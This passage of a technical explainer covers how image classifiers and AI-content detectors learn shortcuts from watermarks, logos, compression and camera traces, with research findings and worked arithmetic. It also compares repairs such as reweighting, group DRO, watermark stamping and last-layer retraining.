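These networks have no class score for a heatmap to explain, so the researchers explained similarity instead. They measured the similarity of two images as the dot product of their lists, and divided it among pairs of regions, one from each image, with a method called BiLRP:

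$$\text{BiLRP} = \sum_k \text{LRP}\big(\phi_k(x)\big) \otimes \text{LRP}\big(\phi_k(x')\big)$$

For each number in the list, the method computes an ordinary LRP heatmap on both images and multiplies every region's share in one by every region's share in the other. Suppose two truck pictures have the lists (3, 1) and (2, 4), so their similarity is $3 \times 2 + 1 \times 4 = 10$. For the first number, the logo contributes 2 and the truck 1 in the first picture, and the logo contributes all 2 in the second. The truck contributes all of the second number in both pictures. The pair of logos then receives $2 \times 2 = 4$, the pair of trucks receives $1 \times 4 = 4$, and the first truck paired with the second logo receives $1 \times 2 = 2$.

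BiLRP showed that when CLIP compared two ImageNet pictures of garbage trucks, its similarity score depended on a text logo in the lower left corner of both, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks themselves. Anders and colleagues had earlier found a watermark in the same corner of pictures in this class, but adding it to other pictures did little harm to networks trained with labels.

Kauffmann and colleagues then trained a new last layer on each extractor to distinguish eight kinds of truck, and another to distinguish sixteen kinds of fish. They tested the truck classifiers again with a similar logo on every picture, and the fish classifiers separately on pictures with and without people, who often hold up the fish they have caught. The accuracies were (in per cent):

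| Extractor | Trucks | Trucks, all with logo | Fish | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained on class labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

All the truck classifiers learned from the same photographs, in which the logo appeared with garbage trucks, but only the one built on CLIP lost much accuracy. The extractor therefore helped determine whether a correlation in the new data became a shortcut. With the logo, the CLIP classifier got 18 fewer of the 400 test pictures right. Of its 78 mistakes with the logo, 43 (55%) were predictions of "garbage truck", compared with less than 15% for the other extractors. The researchers did not test a different logo as a control, but a general disturbance would be unlikely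 to make the classifier choose one class in so many of its mistakes.

The fish results show that an extractor without one shortcut can have another. BiLRP showed that all three extractors matched images by the people in them rather than the fish. Every classifier scored lower on each group separately than on all the fish together, a pattern Zech and colleagues also found with two hospitals. In pictures with people, more than 70% of the mistakes with SimCLR and Barlow Twins fell into the six classes most often photographed with people, compared with 55% for the network trained on labels.

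The consequences could be more serious in medicine. The same researchers built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on medical images and captions. Nearly all the healthy training images came from the NIH, and all the COVID-19 images came from a mixed collection on GitHub. The classifier was right on 88.6% of the test images, including every NIH image. But it wrongly labeled 40% of the healthy GitHub images as COVID-19, and BiLRP traced the similarity between COVID-19 images to text annotations on the scans. The test set had only 25 healthy GitHub images, so the true error rate for such images could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The experiment also didn't compare PubMedCLIP with a second extractor, which might have led to the same fault because the image sources differed by class.

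Users can test for a shortcut by splitting the test set by source and by watermark and reporting results for each group. They can also look up the nearest neighbours of some watermarked images, which requires no labels. If an image's neighbours share its logo rather than its subject, the feature extractor is a poor choice for data in which that logo is common.

### Why captions reward reading

CLIP's training explains its interest in text. Given a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ captions, the network computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ of each image $i$ to each caption $j$. The loss for an image is

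$$\ell_i = -\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a scaling constant. It is low when the image's own caption stands out from the rest. Suppose a batch contains four photographs of garbage trucks, and each caption includes the name of the company painted on the truck. A network that recognises trucks but cannot read can only narrow the choice to four captions, which leaves a loss of $\ln 4 = 1.39$. Reading the name can bring it close to zero. Class labels would not reward this, because all four pictures would have the label "garbage truck".

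According to Kauffmann and colleagues, CLIP attends to text and faces because both help to identify the right caption. A logo in the corner is less useful to SimCLR and Barlow Twins, because cropping often removes it from one of the two copies of an image that these models learn to match, while a person in the centre usually remains in both.

The content of the captions also matters. Palepu and Beam concluded, as their title states, that training on images and text reduced reliance on visual shortcuts in chest X-rays. Radiologists' reports describe the patient and rarely mention the markings on the film, so reading those markings is probably less useful to a network trained to match X-rays to reports.

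Text in an image can cause two different errors. One is a watermark shortcut. CLIP, for example, appears to associate Chinese factory names with cartons, although the names do not include the word an English-speaking user would choose for that class. The other is a typographic attack, which exploits the meaning of the text. If someone sticks a note reading "bus" on a truck, CLIP may answer "bus" even if no picture of a bus in its training data carried such a note.

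Removing watermarked cartons from the training data could weaken the link between Chinese text and cartons, but the model could still read "bus". A user can distinguish these problems by testing three overlays of similar size: the suspect watermark, text that names no class, and the name of a wrong class. If only the suspect watermark shifts predictions towards its class, the model has learned to associate that mark with the class. If a wrong name changes the prediction to the class it names, the user needs a defence against text in general.

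### Traces of the camera and the file

Some marks of origin are too faint to see. JPEG compression discards fine detail and leaves a slight pattern of blocks, while resizing, sharpening and the camera itself leave other traces. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether 47 extractors (which they call visual encoders) preserve these traces. They trained a linear classifier on each extractor's output to identify, for example, which of six levels of JPEG compression an image had. With extractors trained on images and captions, accuracy could exceed 80%, compared with 17% for guessing. When 95% of each picture was covered to hide its subject, the classifier for every one of these extractors still identified which of nine manufacturers made the camera more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

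To test whether the traces affect other tasks, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. They then gave each extractor one picture of a pair as a query and tested whether it could pick out the other. One extractor was almost perfect when all the wrong answers came from the other type of camera, but it scored below 85% when they came from the same type as the query. Sharing a camera type made the wrong pictures look more similar to the query.

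Much of the same team investigated the cause in *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026). They suspected that compression and camera settings go with particular subjects in the training data. In a large web collection, for instance, pictures with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To measure such links, they used Cramér's V, which is 0 if two properties are unrelated and 1 if one determines the other:

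$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(k-1)}}$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts depart from independence, $n$ is the number of images and $k$ is the smaller of the two numbers of categories. $V$ between JPEG settings and class was 0.047 in the usual 1,000-class ImageNet and 0.067 in the version with about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces, but that version also has more images and classes, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

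In a controlled experiment, researchers defined 22 JPEG settings and assigned one to each ImageNet class. They compressed a chosen share of each class with its assigned setting and the rest with randomly picked settings, and trained a ResNet-50 on each version. As the share rose, the network's output contained more information about compression, and compression interfered more with its recognition of objects. Accuracy on the original test images hardly changed when the link between class and setting was weak, and fell when it was strong. Accuracy rose on test images compressed by the same rule as the training set, so a test set prepared that way would have hidden the fault.

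The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and to the camera's make, although the experiment had tied only compression to the class. They seem to have learned to use faint pixel patterns in general.

For captions, the team drew three sets of 6.4 million web images with different strengths of association between subject and camera settings ($V$ of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396). Camera settings consistently interfered most with the networks trained on the set with the strongest association. These $V$ values are not comparable with ImageNet's because they come from different properties and many more categories.

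A trace such as compression has little effect on predictions unless it correlates with the label. Stojnić and colleagues classified each test image by the labels of the most similar training images. In one condition, training images of the right class had the same compression as the test image and all others had a different one. In the opposite condition, only the wrong classes shared the test image's compression. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet differed between the two conditions by 2.7 percentage points for compression and 4.2 for resizing. With the same design, Ramos and colleagues found that extractors trained on captions were usually much more affected. But when they assigned compression at random, or gave all the training images one setting and the test image another, accuracy was only slightly below normal.

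A user should therefore tabulate file format, compression, image size and camera by label, as G-AUDIT does for recorded attributes. If these differ between classes, the next step is to recompress and resize some test images and count how many predictions change. Resaving every training image at one quality setting does not fully solve the problem, because images that were already compressed then carry traces of two rounds of compression and the others of only one. Replacing photographs with generated images may not help either. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on images generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same settings, and it was about as sensitive to the traces as a network trained on photographs.

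### When the label is "AI-made"

Faint pixel patterns can help a detector recognize AI-made images. Stojnić and colleagues found that their more sensitive networks were better at telling generated images from real ones, although the network trained on ordinary ImageNet averaged only 57.3%, where guessing gives 50%. But the makers of image generators now deliberately add marks to their output, and those marks correlate with the label "AI-made".

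Google's system, described in *SynthID-Image* (2025), adds an invisible watermark to a finished picture, whichever model generated it, so the mark has nothing to do with how a generator draws a face or a shadow. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) checked 200 images made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and found the SynthID watermark in 36 (18%). None of the real images had it. The collection dates from when OpenAI was still introducing the mark. By the earlier logit arithmetic, a missing mark should lower the score for "AI-made" by only $-\ln(0.82) = 0.20$ at this rate. If every AI-made training image carried the mark, its absence would count as proof that a picture was real.

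Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, tested that extreme case on speech. They trained two copies of a detector on the same real and synthetic recordings. For one copy they added PerTh, an inaudible watermark, to every synthetic recording. They then tested both on 71,237 recordings and on two other collections. The table gives the equal error rate in per cent, which is the error rate at the cut-off where the detector misses fakes as often as it flags real speech:

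| Test recordings with the watermark | Trained without watermarks | Trained with watermarked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes only | 10.7 | 0.7 |
| None | 13.8 | 31.2 |
| Real speech only | 16.4 | 74.6 |
| All | 12.9 | 17.4 |
| None, ASVspoof 2021 collection | 14.3 | 23.0 |
| None, In-the-Wild collection | 18.7 | 27.4 |

On test data marked like its training data, the detector with the shortcut looked nearly perfect. It failed in three other situations:

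- **Removing the mark hid fakes.** At a fixed cut-off, the detector missed 80% of unmarked fakes, compared with 37% for the other copy.
- **Adding the mark framed real speakers.** It flagged 58% of marked real recordings as fake, compared with 0.3%.
- **It did worse on new material.** Its error rate was about nine points higher on the two outside collections, which had no watermarks to remove.

Marking the real speech raised the error rate of the detector with the shortcut from 31.2% to 74.6%. The paper's abstract describes a rise from 16% to 75%, but those figures are for two different detectors on the same test. The 17.4% equal error rate for marked fakes and marked real speech is also misleading, because this measure uses a new cut-off for each test and so largely hides the effect of a mark that raises every score. At the fixed cut-off, the detector still flagged 58% of the real recordings.

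The experiment is strong evidence for a learned shortcut because the two copies differed only in the watermark, and the copy trained without it performed similarly across tests. Two other detector designs showed the same pattern. When Müller and Debus trained on both marked and unmarked versions of every recording, real and fake, the error rate on unmarked speech returned to 14.4%.

They also tested a commercial detector through its public interface. It flagged 4 of 100 real English recordings as fake when they had no watermark, and 13 when they carried PerTh. The vendor confirmed that its training data contained a lot of speech with this watermark. Three other watermarks gave 10, 7 and 0 false alarms, and the rise from 4 to 7 could easily be chance. The detector caught nearly all fakes whether or not the watermark was removed, so it had evidently learned other signs of synthetic speech too.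 In practice, the shortcut mainly harmed real speakers.

### Tests on video and images

The closest test for visible marks is on video. Wang, Liu and Sun (2025), in *RobustSora*, trained or adapted detectors on real videos without marks and AI-made videos with the generators' overlays. They then erased the marks from AI-made test videos and added the mark of OpenAI's Sora 2 to real ones. After the erasure, the share of AI-made videos correctly identified fell by 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points for all ten detectors. Adding the mark to real videos reduced the share correctly identified by 2.6 to 9.0 points for nine of the ten. Erasing and filling an unmarked area of the same size changed the results by at most 2 points, so editing damage explains only part of the loss.

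One of the ten detectors, D3, involves no training, so it cannot have learned to associate watermarks with AI-made images. It still lost 6.6 points when watermarks were removed and 7.5 when they were added. D3 measures how frames change over time, and a stationary watermark may alter that measurement directly. Some of the loss in the trained detectors may have the same cause. Further training with altered watermarks recovered 3 to 4 points, which is better evidence than the loss itself that those detectors learned a shortcut.

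Invisible watermarks on images have so far made forgeries look more real to detectors, the opposite of the speech shortcut. Wu, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Watermarks Bugs for Deepfake Detectors?*, added three kinds to real and forged faces and tested detectors that were already trained. One detector, EfficientNet, recognised 52.7% of the unmarked forgeries but only 28.3% to 45.3% of the marked ones. It still classified almost all the real faces as real. The watermarks probably covered the traces that the detectors relied on.

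*Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) reports a difference in the same direction for a chat model. Google's Gemini was 10% less accurate on generated faces with the SynthID watermark than on clean controls. The main dataset had only 50 images from each generator, so this is weak evidence about whether Gemini uses the watermark at all.

None of these image studies trained two detectors that differed only in whether the AI-made pictures in their training data had an invisible watermark. The full set of three failures has therefore been shown with such a control only in speech. The same mechanism could well operate in images, but the size of the effect is unknown.

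Detectors of AI-made images learn accidental differences between real and generated files. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) studied GenImage, a large dataset in which the real photographs are JPEG files and the generated images are PNG files, which lose no detail. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) also warns of this difference in several datasets. A detector trained on such data might label a compressed picture real regardless of what it shows. Compressing generated images did make detectors miss them, but compression could also have destroyed the traces of generation.

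Grommelt and colleagues used real photographs of faces that had never been compressed to test a detector trained on GenImage's Midjourney images. The detector classified 80.5% of them as real. This rose to 94.8% after light compression (JPEG quality 95) and to 100% after heavy compression (quality 60). Real photographs have no traces of generation for compression to remove, so the detector must have used compression itself as evidence that an image was real.

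Image size had a similar effect. Each generator in GenImage produces images of one fixed size, while the photographs vary in size. Even after the researchers equalised compression, several detectors did worst on real photographs about as large as the generated images they had trained on. Matching the real and generated training images in compression, size and subject raised ResNet-50's average accuracy across generators from 71.7% to 82.7%, with less than a quarter of the training images. Part of the gain may have come from the researchers also cropping the images differently and compressing the uncompressed test images.

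Before relying on a detector, a user should ask its supplier how many of the AI-made training images carried a mark, and whether the real ones had the same formats and sizes. The user should also test the detector on real and AI-made images, each with and without the mark, all saved in the same way. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses two datasets that are suitable starting points, a version of GenImage with similar compression in both classes and Synthbuster, in which neither class is compressed. The user should count missed fakes and false alarms at the cut-off the detector will use in practice, because the equal error rate can stay the same when all the scores shift.

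A watermark is still useful evidence of where a picture came from, but Müller and Debus recommend reading it with a separate program and not letting the detector use it. The detector then examines unmarked pictures fairly and does not classify a photograph as generated merely because someone has added a watermark.

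## Repairing the data and the training

When a test shows that a mark changes a classifier's answers, the developer can change the training images, change how much each one counts, or retrain part of the network. The choice depends mostly on what the developer knows about the mark and which images carry it. The earlier collection of 1,000 horses and 1,000 cars provides an example for comparing the repairs. Because 200 of the horses and 20 of the cars have tags, a tag adds $\ln(0.20/0.02) = 2.30$ to the logit for "horse".

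### Deleting, cropping and painting out

The simplest repair is to delete every tagged image and train a new classifier from scratch. This removes a fifth of the horse images, leaving 800 horses and 980 cars. The developer then has to give the two classes equal weight again, or the new classifier will predict "car" slightly too often.

Nearly all the tagged images have to be deleted. Suppose a text detector misses 5% of the tags, so that 10 of 810 horses and 1 of 981 cars still have one. A tag is then 12 times as common on horses as on cars, slightly more than before, and a classifier that weighs the evidence correctly would add 2.49 to the "horse" logit when it sees one. Training pushes the classifier less strongly toward using the tag, since the first gradient on the tag's weight shrinks from −90 to −4.5, but in experiments by Yang and colleagues, one to three marked images were enough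 to affect predictions. The developer can check for this failure by stamping the tag on held-out cars and seeing whether the "horse" score still rises.

Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of computation, so a developer might prefer to update the old one. Yang and colleagues tried two methods that approximate retraining without the deleted images, but neither removed the spurious correlation. One of the methods continues training the old network on the remaining images.

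Cropping works when the watermark is always near an edge of the image. The developer must crop every image in every class, because cropping only the watermarked ones would give the horse images a distinctive shape or scale that the classifier could learn instead. Cropping can also cut off parts of the object, such as hooves or wheels, and it cannot remove a watermark that runs across the middle of a carton.

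Painting the mark out keeps all 2,000 pictures. A program fills the marked pixels from their surroundings, which requires an outline of the mark in each image. The fill may leave a smooth or blurred patch. If 20% of horses and 2% of cars have such a patch, the classifier can use it as a shortcut, just as it could use the mark. Filling an area of the same size and position on 180 untagged cars equalises the rates. The developer can test whether the fill leaves a trace by training a small classifier, within one class, to distinguish the filled areas alone from untouched areas.

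*MaskTune* (2022) does not require knowing what the mark is. It covers the parts of each training image that a trained network relied on, then fine-tunes the network for one epoch on the covered images so that it has to use other features. Those features may also be spurious. If the network was already relying on the object itself, such as a horse, the method covers the object. The method also depends on locating what the network uses, and heatmaps are an unreliable guide to that.

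### Stamping the mark on other classes

The developer can make the tag uninformative instead of removing it. Stamping it on 180 more cars gives 200 tagged images in each class. The tag then adds $\ln(0.20/0.20) = 0$, and the classifier can learn from the many tagged cars that a tag does not mean "horse".

This requires knowing which images already have tags. Stamping at random does not. If the developer stamps half of all untagged images, or stamps half of all images so that the new tag covers any old one, the rates come close together:

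| Repair | Horses with a tag | Cars with a tag | Logit a tag should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 | +2.30 |
| Delete tagged images, missing 5% | 10 of 810 | 1 of 981 | +2.49 |
| Stamp 180 cars | 200 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 0 |
| Stamp half of all images at random | 600 of 1,000 | 510 of 1,000 | +0.16 |

These figures assume that the classifier cannot distinguish a stamped tag from a natural one. If the natural tags are slightly blurred by compression and the stamped ones are sharp, the classifier can learn them as two separate marks. The blurred tag still appears on 200 horses and 20 cars and still adds 2.30. The sharp tag appears on 180 cars and no horses, so it becomes evidence for "car". If the developer tests the repair with the same sharp stamp, the false "horse" answers disappear, but natural tags mislead the classifier as much as before.

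An artificial watermark should match the natural one in wording, opacity, size and position, and the developer should add it before the image's final compression. Copying real watermarks from the marked pictures helps. It is safer to add artificial watermarks to some horse pictures as well as car pictures, so that any remaining difference between artificial and natural watermarks does not indicate the class. The final test should include natural watermarks that were not used in the repair.

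### Weighting the groups

If the developer knows the group of every image, reweighting the loss can also make label and tag independent in the weighted training data, without editing any images. These weights differ from inverse-selection weights, which restore the proportions of the outside world, where label and tag may be correlated.

A common choice is to give all four groups the same total weight. Each group then counts as 500 images, so each of the 20 tagged cars counts 25 times, and a few odd pictures among them can distort the result. The usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, gives 279 for these 2,000 images. The developer can make the tag independent of the class with less extreme weights by keeping the overall share of tagged images at 11% and making that share the same in both classes. A tagged car then counts 5.5 times, and the effective sample size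 is about 1,620.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, compare it with ordinary training. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss in group $g$, which has $n_g$ of the $n$ images, the two objectives are

$$\underbrace{\min_\theta \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta)}_{\text{ordinary training}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\min_\theta\, \max_g\, L_g(\theta)}_{\text{group DRO}}$$

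Here are two invented classifiers for the horses and cars:

| Classifier | Tagged horses | Untagged horses | Tagged cars | Untagged cars | Average loss | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

Ordinary training selects A because the 20 tagged cars hardly affect the average loss, while Group DRO selects B. In practice, Group DRO gives each group a weight and raises it while that group's loss is high.

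Both kinds of weighting stop working if the network memorises its training images. A loss of zero multiplied by 25 is still zero, and the worst group's loss is as low as the best group's. Sagawa and colleagues found this on two image datasets. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task was to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men. These are their test accuracies (in per cent):

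| Dataset and training | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual settings | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong weight penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, stopped early | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, usual settings | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong weight penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
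| CelebA, stopped early | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |

With the usual settings, all the networks had nearly perfect training accuracy in every group, and group DRO did not help on CelebA. Penalising large weights or stopping training early prevented memorisation and let group DRO work. The warning sign of memorisation is near-perfect training accuracy on a small group but much lower accuracy on held-out images from that group. On Waterbirds, even with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on held-out images than in training for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant, to give small groups more weight in training.

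### Retraining only the last layer

A network may have learned to recognise horses well but give the tag too much weight in its last layer, in which case the feature extractor doesn't need retraining. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird had the matching background. The network's accuracy on its worst group was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on images with grey backgrounds. The first network had therefore learned what the birds looked like, but its predictions followed the background when the two conflicted.

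Their repair, deep feature reweighting, has four steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
2. Take held-out images with known groups, keep all of the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
3. Run these images through the feature extractor once, discard the old last layer and fit a new one to the resulting lists of numbers. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights sets many of them to zero.
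4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times with different random draws and average the weights.

Once the features are computed, fitting a last layer takes minutes on one graphics processor, even with more than a million images. Finding enough images for the smallest group is harder. If the developer can find only 20 held-out tagged cars, the balanced set has 80 images, far fewer than ResNet-50's 2,048 features. The penalty reduces the risk that the layer will memorise those images but doesn't remove it.

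Kirichenko and colleagues compared the results with other repairs (accuracy in per cent):

| Training | Groups known for | Waterbirds: worst | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst | CelebA: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No images | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation images | 86.7 | 93.3 | 81.1 | 88.0 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation images | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |
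| Last layer only | Validation images | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |

Retraining the last layer did about as well as group DRO with far fewer group labels, but it cannot restore a feature the extractor never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues joined digits to photographs of cars and trucks, as Shah and colleagues had done. When the digit agreed with the label every time, a new last layer could not recover the photograph's class well, but with 99% agreement it could. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, add that a network sometimes computes a useful feature in an earlier layer and discards it before the last one. They fit the new classifier to selected features from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

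### Watermark augmentation and an ensemble on ImageNet

In 2022 and 2023, Li and colleagues combined random stamping with last-layer retraining to address the carton watermark. They overlaid training images from all classes with Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, varying the characters and their number, size and position. They then retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on both the stamped and the original images. Nobody had to label which training images already had a watermark.

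They also built an ensemble to deal with three shortcuts at once: watermarks, backgrounds and surface textures. It has four last layers on one shared feature extractor. One learns from the original images, one from watermarked images, one from images with swapped backgrounds and one from images repainted in the style of artworks, which changes their texture. A fifth layer learns to recognise which of these alterations an image has undergone. If $P(d \mid x)$ is its probability for alteration $d$ and $z_d(x)$ the logits from the matching last layer, the ensemble's logits are

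$$z(x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\; z_d(x)$$

Suppose the layer for original images gives a watermarked goldfish a "carton" logit of 8, and the layer trained on watermarked images gives it 2. If the fifth layer assigns a probability of 90% to "watermarked" and 10% to "original", the combined logit is $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 8 = 2.6$.

These were the results on the ordinary validation images and on ImageNet-W, the marked copies. A smaller gap in either direction is better.

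| Last layer of ResNet-50 | Accuracy, unmarked (%) | IN-W Gap (points) | Carton Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained in the ordinary way | 76.39 | −25.40 | +30 |
| Watermark augmentation | 76.32 | −5.78 | +14 |
| Single layer, all three alterations | 76.03 | −6.71 | +18 |
| Four layers, plain average | 75.82 | −17.77 | +36 |
| Four layers, weighted by the fifth | 76.25 | −6.18 | +10 |

Stamping removed most of the IN-W Gap and barely reduced ordinary accuracy. Part of that improvement probably has nothing to do with cartons, because training on stamped pictures should make the network less sensitive to overlays in general. The Carton Gap measures more directly how much the watermark helps the network recognise cartons, and it fell from a net 15 extra cartons recognised out of 50 to 7. The ensemble lowered it to 5, but a difference of two pictures is little evidence that the ensemble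 handles the watermark better than stamping alone. Its advantage is that it also reduced the texture and background gaps. A plain average did much worse than weighting by the fifth layer.

The fifth layer may have a weakness that ImageNet-W cannot reveal, because ImageNet-W contains only artificial watermarks. During training, the naturally watermarked cartons counted as "original" images, so a new picture with a natural watermark could go mainly to the last layer that learned the shortcut.

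The ensemble also reduced the Carton Gap on two stronger feature extractors, both vision transformers pretrained on unlabelled images. The gap fell from +24 to +6 on one and from +22 to +12 on the other, while ordinary accuracy fell by about a tenth of a point or less.

### Guessing the groups from early errors

Developers often suspect a shortcut without knowing what it is. Just Train Twice, the method in the second row of Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, trains a first network briefly and assumes that the images this network misclassifies are the ones on which the shortcut fails. It then gives those images more weight when training a second network. The method requires an extra training run and is somewhat sensitive to when the first run stops. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) points out that if the first network fits its training images perfectly, there are no misclassified images to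 reweight.

The opposite problem is that the early mistakes may have nothing to do with the mark. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition under which they do. In a simplified model of a network, let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the spurious and core features, and let $\alpha$ be the share of images on which the spurious feature agrees with the label. If

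$$\beta^s\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

then early in training every image on which the feature agrees with the label has an expected loss below $\ln 2$, the loss of a coin toss, and every other image has one above it. The groups can then be read off from the losses. With 95% agreement, the spurious feature has to be only 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. The horse tag agrees with the label on only 59% of the images, so it would have to be about 5.6 times as strong. Real networks differ from the model, but methods that guess groups from early errors seem poorly suited to a mark on a minority of one class.

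Even when the condition holds, the loss does not show how hard the object itself is to recognise. Fazla and Hashemi therefore train two networks. The first learns mainly the shortcut, because after each epoch they give more weight to the images it already classifies easily. They then freeze it and add the logarithm of its probabilities to the second network's output during training, so the second reduces its loss most by learning what the first missed. The accumulated losses of the two networks give each image separate scores for the shortcut and the core feature. The method uses these scores to choose a varied subset of the data. Ordinary training on a tenth of Waterbirds chosen this way raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33%, without group labels for the training images.

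Kirichenko and colleagues note that virtually all methods that claim to need no group labels, including Just Train Twice, choose their settings on validation images with group labels. A developer who has such images could use them to retrain the last layer.

### Whether repairing one shortcut strengthens another

Li and colleagues claim that reducing reliance on one shortcut tends to increase reliance on others, which they compare to Whac-A-Mole. Their main evidence is UrbanCars, a dataset of composite pictures. Each picture shows a car in the centre, a street or country road in the background, and an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow on the right. The task is to classify the car as "urban", such as a sedan, or "country", such as a pickup truck. In the 8,000 training images, the background and the object each match the car's label 95% of the time, independently of each other. In the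 test images, each matches half the time.

The researchers measured reliance on a cue as the drop in accuracy between images like those in the training set and test images where only that cue is wrong. They then tested four repair methods with group labels for one cue but not the other. The methods were group DRO, last-layer retraining, subsampling and domain-independent training. Subsampling trains on the same number of images from each group, and domain-independent training fits a separate last layer for each value of the labelled cue. The last column of the table, recalculated from the published accuracies, gives the difference in accuracy between images where the unlabelled cue is right and images where it is wrong. The labelled cue is right in half of each set.

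| Method | Labelled cue | Drop when only the unlabelled cue is wrong: ordinary → repaired | Growth | Average effect of the unlabelled cue: ordinary → repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Background | 11.3 → 26.9 | ×2.4 | 33 → 40 |
| Domain-independent | Background | 11.3 → 27.0 | ×2.4 | 33 → 28 |
| Subsampling | Background | 11.3 → 36.4 | ×3.2 | 33 → 38 |
| Last layer only | Background | 11.3 → 13.6 | ×1.2 | 33 → 32 |
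| Group DRO | Object | 15.4 → 31.4 | ×2.0 | 37 → 44 |
| Domain-independent | Object | 15.4 → 36.1 | ×2.3 | 37 → 38 |
| Subsampling | Object | 15.4 → 60.2 | ×3.9 | 37 → 64 |
| Last layer only | Object | 15.4 → 19.1 | ×1.2 | 37 → 39 |

Three of the four methods made the unlabelled shortcut two to four times worse by the published measure, but most of that increase disappears when measured by the average effect.

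The two measures disagree because the cues can cancel each other out. Suppose the car's shape adds 2 to the logit of the correct class, and the background and the object each add 3 when they are right and subtract 3 when they are wrong. With a wrong background and a right object, the total is $2 - 3 + 3 = 2$, and the answer is correct. If a repair makes the network ignore the object, the total becomes $2 - 3 = -1$, and the answer is wrong. The background has the same influence as before, but the object no longer offsets it. When both cues are wrong, the same repair improves the total from −4 to −1. The results fit this pattern, since all four methods did better than ordinary training on images with both cues wrong.

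Reliance on the background clearly grew only when subsampling used object labels. Only 5% of each class's 4,000 images have the unusual object, so balancing the groups leaves 800 of the 8,000 training images. A network trained on so little data is more likely to rely on an easy cue, so some of the growth attributed to the repair may come from discarding 90% of the data.

Users are harmed in either case. After subsampling with object labels, accuracy on cars with a wrong background and a right object fell from 82% to 33%. Anyone who repairs one shortcut should test every combination of the known cues, because the first shortcut may have masked a second.

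UrbanCars also shows how guessing the groups can go wrong when there are two shortcuts, because training the first network in Just Train Twice for one more epoch changed which shortcut the method repaired. After one epoch, the ordinary network's predictions matched the background on 82.6% of balanced images and the object on 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were around 71%. With a first network trained for one epoch, Just Train Twice reduced the background drop from 15.3 to 8.1 points but raised the object drop from 11.2 to 13.3. With two epochs, the background drop rose to 23.3 points and the object drop fell to 5.3.

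The ensemble brought both drops below 3 points and cut the drop with both cues wrong from 69.2 to 5.9 points. It had the advantage of exact outlines of the cars and objects, which the researchers used to swap backgrounds and objects between classes. It also required retraining the whole network, since the drop with both cues wrong was still 43.3 points with a frozen feature extractor.

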